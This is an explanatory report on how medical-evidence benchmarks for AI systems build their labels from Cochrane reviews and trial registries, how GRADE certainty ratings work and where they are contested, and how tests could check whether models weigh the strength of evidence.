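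### Systematic reviews

A systematic review takes an average of 67 weeks, according to Polzak and colleagues, who needed about 20 minutes to turn one of its conclusions into a question. At that rate, the 284 questions in MedEvidence took roughly 95 hours. The saving is possible because the reviewers have already searched for the trials, judged their quality and pooled their results. The benchmark's builders only have to translate the conclusions, which they did in four stages:

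1. They selected Cochrane reviews published between January 2014 and April 2024 in which every included study had an abstract in PubMed, a public index of medical papers.
2. Three annotators with one to five years of graduate education read the "Main results" part of each review's abstract. They turned statements that compared an intervention with a control into questions, each with one of five labels.
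3. The annotators identified the studies behind each conclusion from the review's analysis section, which shows how much weight each study carried in the pooled result.
4. They kept a question only if studies with at least 75% of that weight reported numbers for both groups and some statistic on the difference between them.

A review of cholera vaccines shows how the 75% rule works. It pooled two trials, weighted 50.8% and 49.2%, that measured how well two doses of the Shanchol vaccine protected people over two years. The pooled risk ratio was 0.36, but the separate risk ratios were 0.24 and 0.55. If either trial's abstract had left out its figures and the full text had been unavailable, only about half the weight would have remained, and the annotators would have dropped the question. The rule avoids questions that would require a model to guess a pooled result from half the data.

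The annotators didn't need to judge the trials, but they had to convert prose into labels, which loses information. "Reduces" and "may reduce" both become "lower". When the reviewers stated their certainty, the benchmark stores it in a separate field, but a model can score the point without expressing any certainty. "No significant difference" becomes "no difference", which is how the heart-closure item got its label.

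Reviews also go out of date. For *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) wrote 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026, and recorded whether an earlier version of each review had reached the same conclusion. The two versions were comparable for 29 questions, and the conclusion had changed for 11 of them. That is not the rate for all reviews, since reviewers have more reason to update when new trials appear, but it is high enough to make an undated label risky. Some reviews are withdrawn entirely. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* reports this status for 424 (about 4%) of the 9,531 Cochrane reviews collected for SciConBench.

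### Registered trial results

ClinicalTrials.gov is a public registry, run by the US National Library of Medicine, where investigators describe their trials and post the results. They name a primary outcome, the main thing the trial is meant to test, which makes it harder to promote a more flattering outcome after the data are collected. The registry also provides benchmark builders with thousands of results in a format software can read.

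In *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models* (2025), Zhang, Bornet and colleagues used the registry to build CliniFact, a set of 1,970 claims from 992 trials. They downloaded records of 57,422 completed or terminated trials with posted results and kept those that compared an experimental group with a comparator group and gave a P value for a primary outcome. A program then filled in a template with the intervention, the type of statistical test, the comparator and the outcome. One claim is that cilostazol, a drug that prevents clots, is "Non-Inferior or Equivalent" to aspirin for the number of patients who have a stroke.

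The program paired each claim with the abstract of a paper linked to the trial. If the abstract reported the trial's results, the program labelled the pair "evidence" when any of the claim's P values was below 0.05, and "inconclusive" otherwise. If the paper only provided background, the label was "not enough information". More than half of the final items have this third label, so a large part of the test is recognizing that an abstract doesn't report the result.

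The "any P value" rule is too generous. If a treatment does nothing and the investigators run five independent analyses, the chance that at least one falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The rule also ignores the direction of the effect. A treatment that did significantly worse than its comparator would also have a small P value, so the result could be labeled "evidence" for a claim that the treatment was superior.

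"Inconclusive" is a more careful label for a non-significant result than MedEvidence's "no difference", but it can also mislead. One item compares a nerve block with an injection around the joint for pain after surgery. Average pain scores were 2.9 and 3.0, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.8 to 0.6. If doctors regard a difference of less than one point as unimportant, the result is conclusive and shows that the two treatments work about equally well.

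More fundamentally, each registry label describes a single trial. Two trials of the same drug can produce opposite labels, and neither label reflects the combined evidence. CliniFact also leaves the population out of its claims because abstracts often don't describe it. For example, the claim from the cilostazol trial doesn't mention that the participants had already had a stroke.

### What the filters leave out

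Benchmark builders tend to keep the claims that are easiest to turn into questions. To build MedEvidence, Polzak and colleagues started with 6,709 Cochrane publications. Automatic filters left 821 reviews, and annotators took questions from 100 of them without going through all the rest. One filter removed any review with more than 12 references, partly to spare the annotators work. This excludes the treatments researchers have studied most, where a model would have to weigh dozens of trials. Another filter removed any review that included a study without a PubMed abstract, so a single unpublished trial could disqualify a review. Polzak and colleagues acknowledge the resulting selection bias.

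Annotators discarded more questions at later stages, most often because the trial abstracts omitted the outcome or gave no clear statistics for it. This probably affected questions about side effects more than those about main benefits, because abstracts have little room for secondary results. The annotators also discarded any conclusion in which the reviewers had found a difference but were very uncertain about it. As a result, MedEvidence has no questions where the estimate points one way but the evidence is too weak to trust, even though it has an "uncertain effect" label.

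Jarchow and colleagues excluded interventions with only preliminary evidence of safety and efficacy, reasoning that experts need enough evidence to form an opinion. Claims about such interventions are common in longevity medicine and are the hardest to judge. The right response to many of them is that nobody knows yet, and a benchmark that omits them can't test whether a model gives that answer. A yes-or-no label can't record it either. Nineteen of the 25 profiles concern diet, fasting or exercise. The other six concern rapamycin, fisetin, epicatechin and spermidine, but the human evidence that any of these slows ageing is also early, so the line between included and excluded interventions is unclear.

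CliniFact's filters also kept fewer than 2% of the downloaded trials. For claims paired with results, the program kept only trials linked to exactly one results paper. Large trials often lead to several papers, so this rule probably removed some of the most influential trials.

All these filters favour claims with a clear answer in a few accessible documents. Scores on such claims probably overstate how well a model would do on the full range of questions people ask.

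### Standards for building labels

The four pipelines support six standards for building labels. Some rest on measurements, and others on what careful researchers usually do.

| Standard | Support from these cases | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name the source of every label | Med Evidence Bench links each medical criterion to a passage that anyone auditing it can inspect | Convention; nobody has measured how many errors this prevents |
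| State the annotators' qualifications | MedEvidence used graduate-level annotators, and Med Evidence Bench used clinicians | Convention; no head-to-head comparison |
| Have two people label each item independently | CliniFact's reviewers disagreed on 9% of test labels | Evidence |
| Settle disagreements by a stated rule | A senior reviewer decided those cases | Convention; the senior reviewer may also be wrong |
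| Record the version and date | The conclusion changed in 11 of 29 updated Cochrane comparisons | Evidence |
| Record exclusions and their reasons | The filters removed most of the candidate material | Evidence that exclusions are large; the way to report them is convention |

The evidence for double labelling comes from CliniFact. Two groups of reviewers checked the automatic labels on its 394 test items and reached a kappa of 0.85. They disagreed on 9% of the items, or about 35, which might have had a different label if only one group had checked them. That could be an underestimate, because people who start from the same automatic label are more likely to agree with each other.

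The human labels matched the automatic ones in only 80% of cases, which implies that the program had mislabelled about 79 of the 394. Many corrections changed the label to "not enough information", apparently because the reviewers found that the abstract didn't report the result in question. Across the dataset, that label gained 40 items, while "evidence" lost 8 and "inconclusive" lost 32. Zhang and colleagues replaced the program's labels in the test set but kept them for the other 1,576 items, which they used to train and tune models.

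*Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* (Avnat, 2025) shows why a human check also needs a way to settle disagreements. Software generated the paper's 105,222 questions, mostly about diagnosis, from a database of findings from more than 50,000 papers. Two physicians and four medical students tried 100 of the questions and matched the answer key on 82.3% of those they chose to answer. Unless someone rules on the mismatches, readers can't tell how many are errors in the key.

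The qualifications annotators need depend on the task. A graduate student who reads carefully may be as good as a doctor at sorting a reviewer's conclusion into one of five categories, but deciding whether a recommendation fits a patient takes clinical training. Benchmark developers should also disclose when a model did part of the annotation. MedEvidence marks two fields as produced with a model's help, the medical specialty and the share of source studies that agree with the label.

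Gumus documents exclusions well, with a reason for each of the 35 Cochrane records excluded from the 85 found in a search. Thirteen were protocols, which are plans for reviews and have no results, so excluding them does no harm. Ten reported surrogate outcomes, such as a laboratory value that stands in for how patients feel or how long they live. Excluding those matters more, because many claims about drugs and diets concern laboratory values. EvidenceAgentBench falls short on another standard, because one author drafted its scoring criteria and physicians are still reviewing them.

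### When the reason for a verdict is missing

A label can meet all six standards and still be unfair to the model. One MedEvidence question is about people who have both HIV and cryptococcal infection, a fungal disease. HIV treatment can cause a dangerous inflammatory reaction as the immune system recovers, and the model must judge whether starting treatment early makes this reaction more likely than starting later. One of the two trials found a significantly higher risk, and the other found no significant difference. Polzak and colleagues show that a model answered "higher", but the label is "uncertain effect". The Cochrane reviewers were uncertain because the confidence intervals were wide and there were very few cases. Diagnosing the reaction can also be very subjective, and the people who did so knew which treatment each patient had received.

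A model can derive the first two reasons from the numbers. The point about the assessors concerns risk of bias, meaning flaws in how a trial was run that could distort its result, and such details are often only in the full paper. Abstracts in CliniFact average 247 words. MedEvidence supplies full text for 114 of its 329 source articles and only abstracts for the other 215. Its 75% rule checks only whether the supplied text contains enough numbers, so a question can pass as answerable even when the text omits the reviewers' reasons for distrusting those numbers.

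Three other MedEvidence items with a single source show when this matters:

- In a trial of how to monitor feeding in 87 newborns, two babies in one group developed a serious bowel disease and none did in the other. The label is "uncertain effect". The reason is visible in the numbers, and DeepSeek V3 gave it, though it was the only one of 24 models to get the label right.
- A trial in schools compared daily COVID-19 testing with isolation at home. The reviewers were uncertain partly because staff test data were available for only 76% of control schools and 83% of the schools that used daily testing. No model chose "uncertain effect", but the full paper was openly available, so it is fair to count this as a failure.
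- A trial tested methylphenidate, a stimulant, for fatigue in Parkinson's disease. Its abstract reports a significant improvement with the drug and a smaller, non-significant one with placebo, but gives no figures for the placebo group. The reviewers compared the two groups directly and found no difference. All 24 models got this wrong.

DeepSeek V3 made a mistake on the Parkinson's item when it answered that fatigue was lower with the drug. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other don't show that the groups differ. But a careful reader who had only the abstract wouldn't have answered "no difference" either, and would have said that the abstract lacked the necessary figures. If the models received only the abstract, the item also seems to break the benchmark's own rule that a source must give numbers for both groups.

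These cases suggest a seventh standard, that benchmark developers should record the reviewers' reasons with each label and check that the supplied text contains enough of those reasons to support the label. Gumus already stores the reasons reviewers lowered their certainty, and awards a point for naming a reason only on the 34 questions where the review's abstract gives one.

When the material given to the model omits a decisive reason, the best remedy is to supply the full paper, but licences often prevent this. Builders could instead provide the reviewers' assessment of bias, but then the model would only have to weigh a flaw the reviewers had already found. Dropping the question is easiest, but these benchmarks already have too few doubtful claims, and this would remove more of them.

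## How medical evidence is ranked and graded

Reviewers who conclude that a treatment works usually also rate how certain they are. A benchmark that stores these ratings, as MedEvidence does, inherits the faults of the rating method. Cochrane reviews use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which developed from older, simpler rankings of study types.

### The evidence hierarchy

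An evidence hierarchy ranks types of study by how far readers can trust their results on whether an intervention works. One of the first came from the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination, which in 1979 had to decide which routine check-ups were worth doing. The task force put randomised trials at the top and the opinions of respected authorities at the bottom. Later versions placed systematic reviews above single trials. The usual order, from weakest to strongest, is now:

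1. expert opinion
2. case reports and case series, which describe treated patients without a comparison group
3. case-control studies, which start with people who do and don't have the outcome and look back at their treatment
4. cohort studies, which follow treated and untreated people forward in time
5. randomised trials
6. systematic reviews of randomised trials

The main reason for this order is confounding, the distortion of observational studies by differences between treated and untreated people. Suppose that 80% of the people who take a useless drug are healthy, with a 5% risk of a heart attack, and 20% are frail, with a 20% risk. Among people who don't take it, the proportions are reversed. The overall risk is 8% for those who take the drug and 17% for those who don't, so the drug appears to roughly halve heart attacks. If a coin toss had decided who took it, both groups would have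 had about the same mix of healthy and frail people.

Something like this probably happened with hormone therapy after menopause. Women who took it had less heart disease in observational studies. But the Women's Health Initiative, a trial that randomised 16,608 women, reported in 2002 that combined hormones raised the risk of coronary heart disease by 29%. Later analyses attributed part of this difference to timing, because many women in the trial started hormones years after menopause.

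Trials can also blind patients and assessors to who received which treatment, so that their hopes can't bias the results. A systematic review states how it searched for trials, which makes it harder to cite only the convenient ones, but it can't correct flaws in the trials it includes. Expert opinion ranks last because outsiders can't inspect the experience behind it, not because experts are usually wrong.

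### How GRADE works

SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* notes that GRADE starts with study design, as earlier systems did. It differs in two ways. Reviewers rate the whole body of evidence on one outcome, so the evidence on a drug can be rated high certainty for strokes and low certainty for side effects. They can also raise or lower the rating for reasons other than design. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives the procedure that Cochrane reviewers follow.

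Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for judging bias in non-randomised studies, start that evidence at high too, but they normally lower it two levels for confounding, which brings it to low.

Reviewers then look for five reasons to lower the rating. Each usually costs one level, or two if the problem is very serious.

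| Reason | What reviewers look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how investigators ran the studies | In the one study of surgery for a slipped disc, surgeons who knew the treatment rated the results |
| Inconsistency | Results that differ widely without a good explanation | Two cholera-vaccine trials, discussed below |
| Indirectness | People, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question | A question about all heart patients, where most trials enrolled people with diabetes |
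| Imprecision | Few events, or a wide confidence interval | Flight stockings and superficial vein clots: risk ratio 0.45, interval 0.18 to 1.13 |
| Publication bias | Signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished | Fourteen small, mostly industry-backed studies of flavonoids for haemorrhoids, nearly all favourable |

Publication bias is hard to judge because reviewers have to guess at studies they can't see. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the missing studies were found. The US Food and Drug Administration held records of 74 antidepressant trials and considered 38 of them positive. Investigators published 37 of those 38. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, they left 22 unpublished and published 11 as if they had been positive.

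The same paper, part of a series that simplifies GRADE, gives rules for combining trials at low and high risk of bias. If high-risk trials carry most of the weight, reviewers should usually lower the rating. If low-risk trials carry a fair share of the weight and their results differ from those of the high-risk trials, reviewers should use only the low-risk trials and not lower the rating. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, for example, six high-risk trials suggested that patients left hospital 4.4 days sooner and three low-risk trials suggested 1.0 day sooner, so the reviewers used the 1.0-day estimate.

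Reviewers can also raise a rating, mostly for non-randomised studies. Schünemann and colleagues give three reasons:

- The effect is large. Guyatt and colleagues suggest considering one extra level for a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5, and two for one above 5 or below 0.2, since confounding is unlikely to produce effects of that size. Babies who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death, which would earn one level.
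- The effect grows with the dose. The painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of cardiovascular events by 33% at low doses and 119% at high doses.
- Any remaining confounding would have hidden the effect. For-profit hospitals had higher death rates even though their patients were probably less ill.

The simplified version drops the third reason and includes a warning about dose-response. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but the cause turned out to be smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

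The final rating is one of four levels that describe how close the true effect is likely to be to the estimate. High certainty means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate certainty means it is probably close but could be substantially different. Low certainty means it may well be substantially different, and very low certainty means it is probably substantially different.

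### A worked example: cholera vaccines

The cholera-vaccine review that Polzak and colleagues use as an illustration is *Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera*, by Saif-Ur-Rahman, Mamun and colleagues (2024). It covers two vaccines, Dukoral and Shanchol, in five randomised trials:

| Vaccine and follow-up | Trials | Participants | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
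| Dukoral, two doses with or without a booster, two years | 2 | 16,423 | 0.24 (0.08–0.65) | High |
| Shanchol, two doses, one year | 2 | 241,631 | 0.63 (0.47–0.85) | High |
| Shanchol, two doses, two years | 2 | 168,540 | 0.36 (0.16–0.81) | Moderate |
| Shanchol, two doses, five years | 1 | 54,519 | 0.20 (0.15–0.26) | High |
| Shanchol, one dose, two years | 1 | 204,700 | 0.61 (0.53–0.70) | High |

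Vaccine effectiveness is one minus the risk ratio, so two doses of Shanchol prevented 64% of cases at two years. That result started at high certainty because both trials were randomised. The trial in Dhaka had no placebo, and some people moved from vaccinated to unvaccinated areas, but the reviewers didn't lower the rating for bias. That movement would probably have made the vaccine look weaker than it was. They also didn't lower the rating for indirectness, since the trials recruited people in places where cholera is common, or for imprecision, since the confidence interval excludes 1. They planned to test for publication bias only if they found at least ten trials.

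They did lower the rating by one level for inconsistency. The risk ratio was 0.24 in Kolkata and 0.55 in Dhaka. Reviewers measure such disagreement with

$$I^2 = \frac{Q - df}{Q}$$

where $Q$ measures how far the results spread around the pooled estimate, relative to their standard errors, and $df$ is the number of trials minus one. Here $Q$ was 19.91, so $I^2$ = 18.91 / 19.91, or 95%. Roughly speaking, chance accounts for only 5% of the variation.

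The reviewers left the rating for Dukoral at high even though $I^2$ was 96% and the two trials found risk ratios of 0.14 and 0.39. They could have argued that the results differed because one trial followed military volunteers for five months and the other followed the general public for two years. But then the pooled estimate of 76% protection describes neither group, and the only two-year trial found 61%. For both vaccines, the trials all found protection but differed on how much, so it is hard to see why the reviewers lowered only Shanchol's rating by a level.

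The Shanchol rating also rests on doubtful arithmetic. *Oral Cholera Vaccine Efficacy and Effectiveness* reports that the Kolkata trial recorded 20 cases among 31,932 vaccinated people and 68 among 34,968 people on placebo over two years, an efficacy of 67%. The Cochrane table implies 76% (a ratio of 0.24). The number of participants from that trial falls from 66,900 in the one-year analysis to 63,998 in the two-year analysis, so the Cochrane figure probably covers only the second year, which would explain the difference. With at most 88 cases, the confidence interval around 0.24 should be at least as wide as 0.15 to 0.39, but the review gives 0.19 to 0.30. Correcting the interval would lower $I^2$ to 87% or less. That may still justify the lower rating, but a benchmark that copied the word "moderate" would not show the problem.

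Other groups have looked at much the same evidence and described it differently. *Cholera GRADE evidence recommendation tables* (2020), prepared for vaccine advisers, rates the evidence "moderate to high". *Oral vaccines for preventing cholera* (2024), from the Finnish national guideline service Käypä hoito, cites the Cochrane review and an older meta-analysis and grades them B on its own scale. It estimates protection at 50 to 60% over the first two years. *Protection from killed whole-cell cholera vaccines* combines five trials with ten observational studies, which the Cochrane reviewers excluded.

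### Certainty, size, recommendation and truth

In everyday speech, "strong evidence" can mean that a treatment has a big effect, that reviewers are sure of the effect, or that doctors recommend it. A benchmark needs to distinguish these three meanings from one another and from whether the claim is true.

The size of an effect is different from the certainty of the evidence for it. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of stockings worn on long flights, which cut symptomless clots from 10 to 1 per 1,000 low-risk travellers, with high certainty. The stockings also reduced swelling by 4.7 points on a ten-point scale, a huge effect, but the certainty was low because the investigators used an unvalidated measure and knew who had worn stockings. The same effect can also look large or small depending on how it is stated. The cholera vaccine Shanchol prevented two-thirds of cases in Kolkata,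 but this was only about 1.3 cases per 1,000 people over two years, or one for every 760 people vaccinated.

Certainty depends on which claim the reviewers are rating. *Core GRADE 2* (2025) tells them to choose a threshold first, which may be no effect or the smallest difference that patients would care about, and to lower the rating if the confidence interval crosses it. For two doses of the cholera vaccine Shanchol, the interval at two years was 0.16 to 0.81. That is precise enough for the claim that the vaccine prevents some cholera, but not for the claim that it prevents at least half of cases, because the interval includes 0.5. A benchmark item that asks for a certainty rating without stating the threshold may therefore have two defensible answers.

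Because recommendations also depend on harms, costs and preferences, the vaccine advisers' table has separate rows for the certainty of the evidence, the size of any undesirable effects and how important the outcomes are to people. Doctors recommend some treatments very strongly without formal studies, because patients nearly always did badly before the treatment was available and do far better with it. Guyatt and colleagues give adrenaline for anaphylactic shock and dialysis for terminal kidney failure as examples.

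A claim's truth doesn't depend on its certainty rating. In 2015, trials had not established whether heart closure prevented strokes, but if later trials are right, it was already doing so in suitable patients. A claim can also be true when the estimate behind it is wrong. Suppose a poor study finds that a diet halves the risk of diabetes, and reviewers rate the certainty very low, meaning they expect the true reduction to differ substantially from 50%. If it is 15%, they were right to distrust the estimate, but the diet still lowers the risk. An AI system that says it is false that the diet lowers the risk makes a factual error, which is different from overstating the evidence by calling the claim proven.

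### Objections from philosophers

John Worrall attacks the usual reason for putting randomised trials near the top, in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002), and *Why There's No Cause to Randomize* (2007). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Randomised trials are supposed to be special because chance balances all confounders, known and unknown.
2. In any one trial, chance may leave a factor unbalanced, and there are indefinitely many factors, so at least one probably is.
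3. Investigators can balance the known factors without randomising.
4. Randomisation does stop doctors from steering certain patients towards one treatment, but other procedures could do that too.
5. So randomised trials have no special authority over well-controlled studies of other kinds.

The second premise is correct. With 20 independent factors, each with a 5% chance of a marked imbalance, the chance of at least one is 64%. But the statistician Stephen Senn argues in *Seven Myths of Randomisation in Clinical Trials* (2013) that a valid trial doesn't need every factor to balance. Only their combined effect on the outcome matters, and the confidence interval already allows for how much that effect varies by chance. In an observational study, the confidence interval doesn't allow for unknown confounders. Senn's argument seems right for a trial that goes to plan, but it is weaker when many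 patients drop out, because the remaining groups are no longer the ones that randomisation created.

Nancy Cartwright accepts that a good trial can establish a causal claim, but only about the people in it. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie argue that:

1. A treatment needs help from other conditions to produce its effect.
2. Those conditions may be present in the trial and absent elsewhere.
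3. The trial result doesn't tell us what the conditions are, or where they hold.
4. So predicting the effect somewhere else requires further knowledge that the trial can't supply.

One example is a nutrition programme that taught mothers in Tamil Nadu, India, how to feed their children. A similar programme in Bangladesh did little, apparently because husbands did the shopping and mothers-in-law shared out the food.

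Defenders of GRADE can reply that indirectness covers this, but Cartwright's point still holds. Readers can tell from a rating lowered for indirectness that the effect may differ in their own population, but not what effect to expect there. Schünemann and colleagues also cite evidence that relative effects tend to hold steady across populations, even though absolute effects don't. A drug that always cuts risk by a quarter, for example, lowers an 80% risk to 60% and a 20% risk to 15%. But relative effects can change too. In the older meta-analysis that Käypä hoito cites, two doses of cholera vaccine prevented 64% of cases in people aged five and over but only 30% in younger children.

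Jacob Stegenga wants to abandon evidence hierarchies altogether, and *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014) includes GRADE among its targets. The paper argues that a hierarchy ranks evidence by type of study, while how far a study deserves trust also depends on its size, its blinding, how many people dropped out and whether it measured the right thing. Those features can matter more than the type, so a ranking by type will sometimes put a bad trial above a good cohort study. GRADE treats study design only as a starting point that reviewers can correct, but Stegenga replies that the corrections depend on judgment, and reviewers' judgments differ. *Is Meta-Analysis the Platinum Standard of Evidence?* (2011) makes the same complaint about systematic reviews, in which choices about what to include can lead two teams to opposite conclusions. How serious this problem is depends on how often raters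 agree in practice.

The last objection is that hierarchies neglect mechanisms. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), argue that a causal claim in medicine normally needs both evidence that the outcome changes with the treatment and evidence of a mechanism by which the treatment could change it. A correlation alone may come from confounding, and a mechanism may be too weak to matter or be cancelled out by another.

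Critics answer that plausible mechanisms have misled doctors badly. After a heart attack, patients with extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, and 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. This is a good reason not to rely on mechanism alone, which Russo and Williamson don't recommend either, but it doesn't show that trials can do without evidence of mechanism. The Cochrane reviewers found no efficacy trials of Euvichol, a cholera vaccine with the same formula as Shanchol. They thought it reasonable to apply the Shanchol results because both vaccines produce similar antibody responses, which is a sensible argument from mechanism.

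### Smoking and rapamycin

Scientists are as sure that smoking causes lung cancer as they are of almost anything in medicine, even though nobody has randomised people to decades of smoking. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill followed British doctors and reported ten years of results in *Mortality in Relation to Smoking* (1964). Lung cancer killed 0.07 in every 1,000 non-smokers a year. The rate was 0.57 for men who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more, about 32 times the rate in non-smokers.

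The statistician R. A. Fisher objected that an inherited trait might cause both a taste for cigarettes and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out in 1959 what this would require. Suppose smoking does nothing, and a trait that multiplies the risk by $r$ is present in a share $p_1$ of smokers and a smaller share $p_0$ of non-smokers. The risk in smokers relative to non-smokers is then

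$$\frac{1 + p_1(r-1)}{1 + p_0(r-1)} < \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

A trait could explain smokers' ninefold risk only if it were more than nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers, however dangerous it was. Nobody had found such a trait. Researchers had also produced tumours by painting tobacco tar on mice, which suggested a mechanism. Under GRADE, cohort studies like these start at low certainty and rise two levels, to high, for a relative risk above 5. They also show a dose-response gradient, which is another reason to raise certainty but isn't needed here. A strict hierarchy by study type would rank them below a small, badly run trial.

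Rapamycin is the reverse case, because the experiments are good but were done in mice, not people. Transplant patients take the drug to suppress their immune systems, and some other people take it in the hope of slowing ageing. In *Rapamycin Fed Late in Life Extends Lifespan in Genetically Heterogeneous Mice* (2009), Harrison, Strong and colleagues started treatment at 600 days of age, which is late in a mouse's life. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males, and the result held at three laboratories. Later experiments with higher doses found larger gains.

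The human trials are short and measure other things. In one from 2014, six weeks of everolimus, a drug related to rapamycin, improved older people's response to a flu vaccine by about 20%. In the PEARL trial, reported in 2025, people were given a placebo or 5 or 10 mg of rapamycin a week for 48 weeks, and 114 finished. Abdominal fat, the main outcome, did not change significantly. Women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain, but these were secondary results in a small subgroup.

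Neither trial could show whether anyone lived longer. A reviewer who applied GRADE to the claim that rapamycin extends human life would have to rely on mouse studies, which are very indirect evidence, or on flu antibodies and muscle, which are surrogates for lifespan, so the rating could hardly be better than very low. On Russo and Williamson's view, the claim has half the evidence it needs, since biologists understand a good deal about how the drug works but have no evidence that human mortality changes with its use. Cartwright's worry applies too. Zhavoronkov and Mishra (2026), in *Control Laws in Aging and Longevity*, suggest that rapamycin may help someone whose metabolism is overactive and harm a frail person who has a wound to heal. Their suggestion comes from a theoretical model rather than a trial, but if it is right, the drug's effect would depend on the patient.

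The claim may still be true. A fair label would say that the effect on human lifespan is unknown and the certainty very low.

### How often trained raters agree

Researchers can test Stegenga's complaint about judgment. In an early pilot of GRADE, Atkins and colleagues (2005) had 17 people independently rate the evidence on 12 questions. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.82 across the questions.

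Mustafa and colleagues (2013) found better agreement after training. Ten students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group each did two practice exercises and then rated the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. With GRADE, the reliability coefficient for two raters (1 is perfect) rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. These coefficients aren't kappas, so they can't be compared directly with the pilot's. Working Group members are also more practiced in the method and more committed to it than most reviewers. Even so, GRADE clearly produced more agreement than unaided judgment.

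Agreement is worse one step earlier, when reviewers judge the bias in each trial. Cochrane's current tool, RoB 2, covers five areas: randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome and selective reporting. The overall verdict is low risk, some concerns or high risk. Guyatt and colleagues describe the tool's reliability as low, a finding first reported by Minozzi and colleagues (2020). In that study, four raters applied RoB 2 to one outcome from each of 70 trials. Kappa for the overall verdict was 0.16, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.24, even though the raters spent an average of 28 minutes on each outcome. In a 2022 follow-up, raters received written instructions tailored to the review, and kappa rose to about 0.4.

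Part of the disagreement comes from reviewers using different thresholds for high risk. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review that treated a study as high risk if it failed a single item, another that required two failures out of seven, and a third that required three out of eight. Reviewers also don't always follow their own rules. Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues, who used an older Cochrane tool, wrote that one unclear item would make a trial's overall risk unclear, but they rated two trials as low risk even though each had at least one unclear item.

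A low kappa for risk of bias in single trials doesn't necessarily make the final GRADE rating unreliable, because bias is only one of five reasons to lower the rating and many disagreements about it won't change the level. But a benchmark that marks "moderate" wrong because one review team wrote "high" is partly testing whether the model can predict that team's habits. Benchmark builders could give partial credit for a neighbouring level or have more raters grade each item. In Mustafa and colleagues' study, reliability reached about 0.8 with four raters.

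## Testing whether AI systems respect the strength of evidence

Once a benchmark stores a certainty rating for each claim, its builders can test whether an AI system's answers reflect it. Suppose someone asks whether a supplement prevents heart attacks. A cohort study found a benefit, and an equally large randomised trial found none. A good answer does three separate things, and a system can manage one of them and fail the others:

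- It gives more weight to the stronger study when studies conflict.
- It states the certainty of the evidence correctly.
- It words the claim to match that certainty, for example "may make little or no difference" when the certainty is low.

### Items that isolate each behaviour

An ordinary question mixes the three together. To separate them, a builder can write pairs of items that are identical except for one feature:

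| Behaviour | What the model receives | What differs within the pair | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Two studies with conflicting results | Which of the two was randomised | The verdict follows the randomised trial |
| Rating certainty | A summary of all the evidence on one outcome | One reason for doubt, such as a wide confidence interval | The stated level drops |
| Wording | A finding with its certainty rating supplied | The rating | "Reduces" becomes "probably reduces" or "may reduce" |

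One version of a test item might describe a cohort study of a supplement with a risk ratio of 0.70 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.89) and a randomised trial with a risk ratio of 1.02 (0.80 to 1.30). The other version swaps the designs, so the trial has the risk ratio of 0.70 and the cohort study has 1.02. A model that takes account of design should rate the benefit as unproven in the first version and probable in the second. A model that always follows the positive study's result, or always rates the evidence as mixed, will give the same answer to both. It could get half of such items right if each version were scored separately, but it scores zero if both answers in a pair must be correct.

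When a benchmark builder changes "cohort" to "randomised" in an abstract, the rest of the abstract has to fit the new design. Cohort studies adjust for age and smoking, while trials describe how they allocated patients, so the builder has to rewrite the sentences on those methods. The outcome, sample size and length have to stay the same. Both studies should also be well run, so that design is the only reason to prefer one of them.

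The benchmarks below mostly vary other things, or nothing at all, so their results are harder to interpret.

### When studies conflict

An early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan and colleagues, 2024), tested models on 238 contentious questions using conflicting web pages rather than trials. Wang and Chen, in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), summarise the study as showing that models often put surface relevance ahead of deeper reasoning. Because the questions had no definitive answers, the test could show what influenced a model's answers but not whether they were right.

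In 2025, MedEvidence used Cochrane labels to supply the missing answers. The best of the 24 models scored 62.4%, and all 24 got the same 53 questions wrong. Every model did badly when the label was "uncertain effect", and the better ones often confused it with "no difference". These models are now old, but the dispute over what their errors mean still matters to anyone designing such a test.

Polzak and colleagues concluded that the models lacked scepticism towards weak findings. Their evidence was that accuracy rose with both the certainty the reviewers had reported and the share of source studies that agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when all the sources agreed with the review, and 41% when none did.

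The researchers also tried telling the models to weigh study quality. They prompted each model to act as a Cochrane author, record each study's design and population, and then grade the study using a table that ranks evidence from systematic reviews down to expert opinion. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%. The table may not have helped much because the sources were reports of randomised trials, and ranking by study type does little to separate good trials from bad ones.

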